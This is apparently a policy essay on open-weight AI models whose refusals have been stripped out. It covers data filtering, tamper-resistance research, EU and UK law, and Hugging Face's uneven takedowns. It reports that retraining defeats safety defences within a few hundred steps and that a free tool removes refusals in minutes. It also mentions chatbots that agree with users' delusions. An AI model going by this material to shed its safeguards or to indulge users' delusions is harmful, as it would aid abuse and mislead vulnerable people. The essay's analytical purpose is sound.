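Security testers and vaccine researchers might want the knowledge that a filter removes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative: confining a subject to certain weights during training so that the developer can delete them afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer could then get two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. That would suit vaccine researchers better than a filter does, although the developer would have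 to keep the complete version from leaking.

### Training a model to resist changes

Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but a filter can't help once a model has learned the material. Researchers have tried to make a finished model's safeguards harder to undo. Some expose the model to simulated tampering during training and adjust it until the tampering achieves less. Others try to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects, or train it to forget them, a method called unlearning.

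Casper, who has worked on such methods, says of the field's progress that "it hasn't been going so well". Inventors of these defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful training. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers do the testing, the best defences last several hundred training steps at most. Defences that hold up for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so a novelist who never intended to train the model for harm would still get clumsier prose from it.

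These methods may still be useful alongside filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that scrambling could stop a filtered model from using a dangerous document it was given, which filtering alone can't do. But none of their combinations withstood a more determined attack. They also found that teaching a model false information about the subject often raised its test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught it what biology questions look like.

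Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems with open-weight models, including whether tamper resistance can ever be a serious barrier. Thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that raised the cost tenfold might still leave it at only hundreds of dollars. Making suitable data hard to get may work better, but they say nobody knows how much that would slow an attacker down.

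Developers also rarely test whether their models could be retrained to cause harm. According to the same survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so before release. Better tests wouldn't make a model safer by themselves, but they would show its developer the risks before release, ideally while access was still limited enough to change course.

### Harms that need no rare knowledge

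Filtering suits biological weapons because the useful knowledge is precise and comes from relatively few documents. Hacking is a harder case. Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering can easily separate attack from defence, since understanding a flaw helps people both exploit it and fix it. A model without that knowledge might be safer to release but would be much less useful to the charity's technician testing her own website.

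Filtering training data may not work at all against abuse. A bully's messages or a fake story about a polling station require no specialist facts. A model learns insults from novels, court reports and ordinary arguments, and persuasion from advertising and speeches. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove knowledge but not what they call propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which, after safety tuning, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained with it. A model may need examples of cruelty in its training data to recognise and avoid it.

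A stricter filter would also limit writers far more here. To keep a model from producing racist abuse, a developer might have to remove so much racist language that the model couldn't write dialogue for a segregationist landlord. A bully could still use it to write plain, nasty sentences, which would be enough for abuse.

Refusals can reduce these harms somewhat, but only while they stay in place. Somebody who wants to harass a classmate or flood a forum with lies can download a copy with the refusals removed. People harmed by a chatbot that agrees with their delusions usually haven't set out to defeat a safeguard, and many will use whatever model came with an app. Careful tuning of the ordinary version can therefore protect them, even if anyone with a little skill could remove that tuning.

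## Who may set limits: licences, hosting sites and law

A refusal-removed model usually passes through several parties before it reaches a user such as a novelist. A developer trains the original and publishes its weights, a modifier removes the refusals, and a host such as Hugging Face stores the result. A deployer may also build an app around it. One person can fill several of these roles, but the law treats each role differently. Most developers are companies with addresses and lawyers, while many modifiers are anonymous and nobody sees what users do at home. Rules are therefore easiest to enforce against developers, even though they are the furthest from any actual crime.

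### What a developer can demand

Developers publish weights under licences, which can forbid uses such as fraud or forbid anyone to remove the safeguards. If somebody breaks the terms, the developer can sue them or ask a host to delete their copy. But the developer has to find them first, and a person planning fraud won't worry much about breach of contract. The licences also rely largely on copyright, and courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, which are numbers produced by a training program.

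European rules give developers a small reason to choose permissive licences. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts the developers of some open models from keeping technical documentation, sharing it with companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require an exempt model's licence to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The licence may still include specific safety terms against uses that would seriously endanger the public, as long as these are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. The developer may also check who its users are.

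A term against building weapons would probably pass this test, but a term against removing refusals might not, because the licence has to grant the right to modify the model. A developer could still ban removing refusals if it did the extra paperwork.

The AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk" apply even to developers who give their models away. A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to seek a model's recall. A recall would end official downloads, but it wouldn't remove copies on other sites or on people's own disks.

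### Deciding before release

Because copies persist, the decision to publish matters more than anything in the licence. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for shared standards to guide that decision. Evaluators would assess the risks a model poses at its level of capability, then decide whether it was safe to release or needed more safeguards first. Stricter conditions would apply to more advanced models, and some weights might go only to verified users with approved purposes.

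One complaint is that release decisions rest on developers' judgment alone. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing, which included training the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. The complaint is a little dated for the largest models in Europe, now that the European Commission can fine their developers, but it still holds in much of the world.

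OpenAI's comparison with existing models is a sensible use of marginal risk, but Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline shifts with each release. Suppose each new open-weight model is 10% more dangerous than the one before. Each release adds only a little risk, yet after ten releases the newest model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. A fixed limit would detect this cumulative increase, unlike a comparison with last month's models.

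Staged release would probably affect most novelists very little, because the models that fit on a home computer would be in the lowest tier. But a verified user can leak the weights, and an activist in an authoritarian country may not dare to prove who they are. Staged release also needs the cooperation of the makers of the best open-weight models, who are currently mainly Chinese companies.

### Whether removing refusals makes someone a provider

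The AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the person or company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission checks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

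A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, which was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, this comes to roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone modifying the model would have to use more than a third of that, which means training it on about 1.8 trillion more tokens. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore missing knowledge to their filtered models, they used about 300 million tokens, or one six-thousandth as many. Removing refusals can take even less work. According to NPR, an automated tool can do it in a few minutes.

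Removing refusals therefore takes far less computing than the Commission's threshold. This is also true of bigger models, because the threshold rises with the computing used to train the original.

A modifier could arguably become a provider without reaching the one-third mark, because that figure is only an indication and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. If a model can break into company networks, removing its refusals might change the risk a great deal while using almost no computing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this reading, as it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third mark. Neither document is binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still disagree.

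The Commission's reasoning also supports placing responsibility on the original developer rather than the modifier. It justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But any developer can foresee that somebody will remove a model's refusals, so it would be more consistent to expect the developer to test the model without its refusals before release.

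For now, someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result is very probably not its provider. A hobbyist has another possible defence, because putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the model is free.

For most models, a modifier who became a provider would mainly have to document the changes and the new training data, and have a policy on copyright. These duties would not prevent the modifier from uploading the model. The modifier would have to assess and reduce the dangers only for a systemic-risk model.

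Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a novelist who trains a model on her own chapters may use more computing than somebody who removes its refusals. A rule based on what the alteration does would distinguish the two better, but somebody would have to test thousands of altered models to apply it.

### What Hugging Face takes down

If a developer uploads a model to somebody else's site, the Commission regards the developer, not the site, as the provider. Other laws therefore determine what the site must remove, and it may choose to remove more under its own policy.

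Hugging Face's policy prohibits content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms, says that before uploading, people must also take steps to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse, including child abuse material. The company can delete models and suspend accounts, and users can complain by email. It can also restrict models case by case even when they break no listed rule, though ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for doing so.

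None of this settles whether a model with its refusals removed may stay on Hugging Face. Its maker may have designed it to answer everything, which is different from designing it to break into a hospital's computers. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker investigated how the company handles this distinction. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. But it left up another altered GLM-5.3 by the same maker, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The maker claimed that this version refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other people openly advertised for cyber attacks also stayed up. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

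A rule about advertised purpose is easy to get around, because a maker can delete two words from a model's name and re-upload the same weights. The rule still has some value, because Hugging Face can apply it without testing thousands of models, and a beginner searching for an attack tool will have a harder time finding one. But it will catch some legitimate work, since professional security testers use "offensive" to describe what they do for clients. The bigger problem is that Hugging Face seems to have applied the rule to one model and ignored others like it.

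Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone is different. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the scientific foundations for removing refusals, said, "I honestly feel a bit torn." His uncertainty is understandable, because the same uploaded model saves a penetration tester an afternoon's work and gives a stranger something he might never have managed to make.

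Models deleted from one host can also reappear on another. In 2025, the image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had re-uploaded some of them to Hugging Face. If 5,000 is close to the full number, roughly nine in ten didn't reappear there, so the deletions may have made these models less available. But the rest could be on other sites, and Hugging Face has had trouble enforcing even its clearest rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site explicitly made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which its policy forbids.

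### Images that Europe and Britain ban

Lawmakers have gone furthest on sexual images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

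A company breaks these rules if it offers a system for that purpose. It also breaks them if it hasn't taken reasonable precautions and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification. The European Union lists refusal training, cleaning the training data and filtering the output among the possible precautions. It also accepts that what a company can reasonably do about misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source.

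The developer of an open image generator isn't responsible for what people produce after removing its refusals if the removal counts as a "significant technical modification". If a change that takes minutes with a free tool doesn't count as significant, the developer has to guard against it, and no known safeguard in the weights can do that reliably. Because the two tests are legally separate, a court could find the change too small to make the modifier a provider but big enough to relieve the developer, though that would be strange. Somebody who uploads only weights might also argue that they haven't offered a system, because the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system.

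The ban on use is narrower, applying only to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who makes lawful pictures with a generator that lacks safeguards doesn't break it, and neither does someone who produces a forbidden image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes purely personal, non-professional use. To act against someone making these images privately at home, police would have to rely on other criminal law, which the new bans leave in place.

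Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service. Because the offence covers possession, it can apply to someone who only keeps such a tool at home. People have a defence if they received the tool without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. A host isn't liable if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly once it finds out.

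The government had not brought this part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* into force by 25 August 2026. A briefing by the law firm DWF, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists offences involving generators of intimate images among those already in force.

In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the British government promises that the child abuse offence won't criminalise AI developers. The offence targets people who optimise an ordinary model to make abuse images, for instance by training it on pictures of a particular child. Investigators found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The offence is harder to apply to a model whose maker removed all its refusals. Such a model may be able to produce abuse images, but prosecutors would presumably have to show that somebody adapted it for that use.

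The British offence covers images, and the European ban borrows a definition concerned mainly with visual material and live performances. A model that produces only text falls largely outside both. They therefore don't stop the novelist from using one to write her murderer, or even her most disturbing chapter, but they also don't stop a man from using one to write sexual stories about a neighbour's child. Other laws may cover him, depending on the country and what he does with the stories. Britain's Act also extends an existing ban on possessing guides to child abuse, so that it will include guides to generating abuse images.

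### What American law leaves open

The United States appears to have no general federal ban on publishing or altering a model's weights. A 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government monitor open weights and prepare to respond, rather than restrict them or simply promote openness. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) limits the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", which are now more than two years old. Someone could agree with that advice for 2024 and still think that a downloadable model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability warrants restrictions.

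The US government has since moved towards promoting open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and Özcan and colleagues describe Washington as seeing geostrategic value in advanced ones. Congress has paid some attention to the risks. NPR reports that in late April 2026, House members watched the counterterrorism centre where Samuel Hunter works demonstrate models with their refusals removed. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was frightened by how readily available the software was on "kind of the black market". In fact, anyone can download thousands of these models from one of the best-known sites in the industry, which is arguably worse than a black market. It is also far from certain that the demonstration will lead to a bill.

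Some states have moved to protect people who run models. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires any state restriction on the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The law would make it hard for Montana to stop people from running refusal-removed models at home. It doesn't protect people who use models for fraud, bind Congress or require Hugging Face to host anything.

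A federal restriction would face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts haven't settled how that protection applies to a model's output or its weights. Salib's view that nobody is speaking when a model produces text has had some support. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. But readers have First Amendment rights too, and a novelist who edits and publishes a model's monologue is clearly speaking.

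Model weights may not count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a file of several billion numbers for its ideas. Even if weights do count as speech, the government might still be able to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could reason similarly about a model altered for hacking. A law against models that express racist or unpatriotic opinions would be much harder to defend, because it would target the opinions themselves.

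### Possession, distribution and use

A rule against having a model, a rule against passing it on and a rule against using it for harm affect different people. Nobody has measured the effects of these rules, so the comparison below is a judgement based on how they would work.

| Rule | Lawful expression it restricts | Harm it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| No one may possess a refusal-removed model | A great deal, including private drafts that nobody else will read | All kinds in principle, but only where police search a computer |
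| No one may possess a tool made for child abuse images | Almost none | Abuse images, including cases where police find the tool first |
| No one may distribute refusal-removed models | A moderate amount, since writers would have to alter their own | Mainly attackers who lack the skill or patience to do the same |
| No one may distribute altered versions of the most capable models | Little, since few writers can run them | Some hacking, and possibly some help with weapons |
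| No one may use a model to commit fraud, harassment or another crime | Very little if the crimes are narrow | All kinds, but usually after somebody has been hurt |

The general ban on possession has the worst trade-off of the five. It would restrict every novelist who uses such a model, and the police would rarely discover an attacker's copy before they had some other reason to seize his computer. Britain's narrower offence is easier to justify because the tool it covers has almost no lawful use, like Mill's hypothetical poison that people buy only for murder.

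Rules on distribution are harder to judge. They don't stop a competent criminal, who can alter the original model himself. Their value depends on how many less competent ones would give up, and nobody has a good estimate of that. But a host could get much of the benefit with little effect on writers by concentrating on the strongest models. Many altered models are small enough to run on a laptop, while the full GLM-5.3 needs far more computing power than a novelist is likely to own. If Hugging Face refused altered copies of models above some tested level of hacking ability, most people who write fiction at home wouldn't notice. The company would have to keep adjusting that level as smaller models improved, and other sites would have to do the same.

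That still leaves harassment, false election notices and sexual stories about real children, which a small model can write well enough. Only rules on use cover these without restricting novelists. Such rules work badly when the model runs on a private computer, because the police usually learn of the crime from its victim. They can work much better against companies that sell access to altered models. These companies see their customers' requests, so a government could require them to check customers' identities and act on signs of abuse, without interfering with what people write on their own computers.
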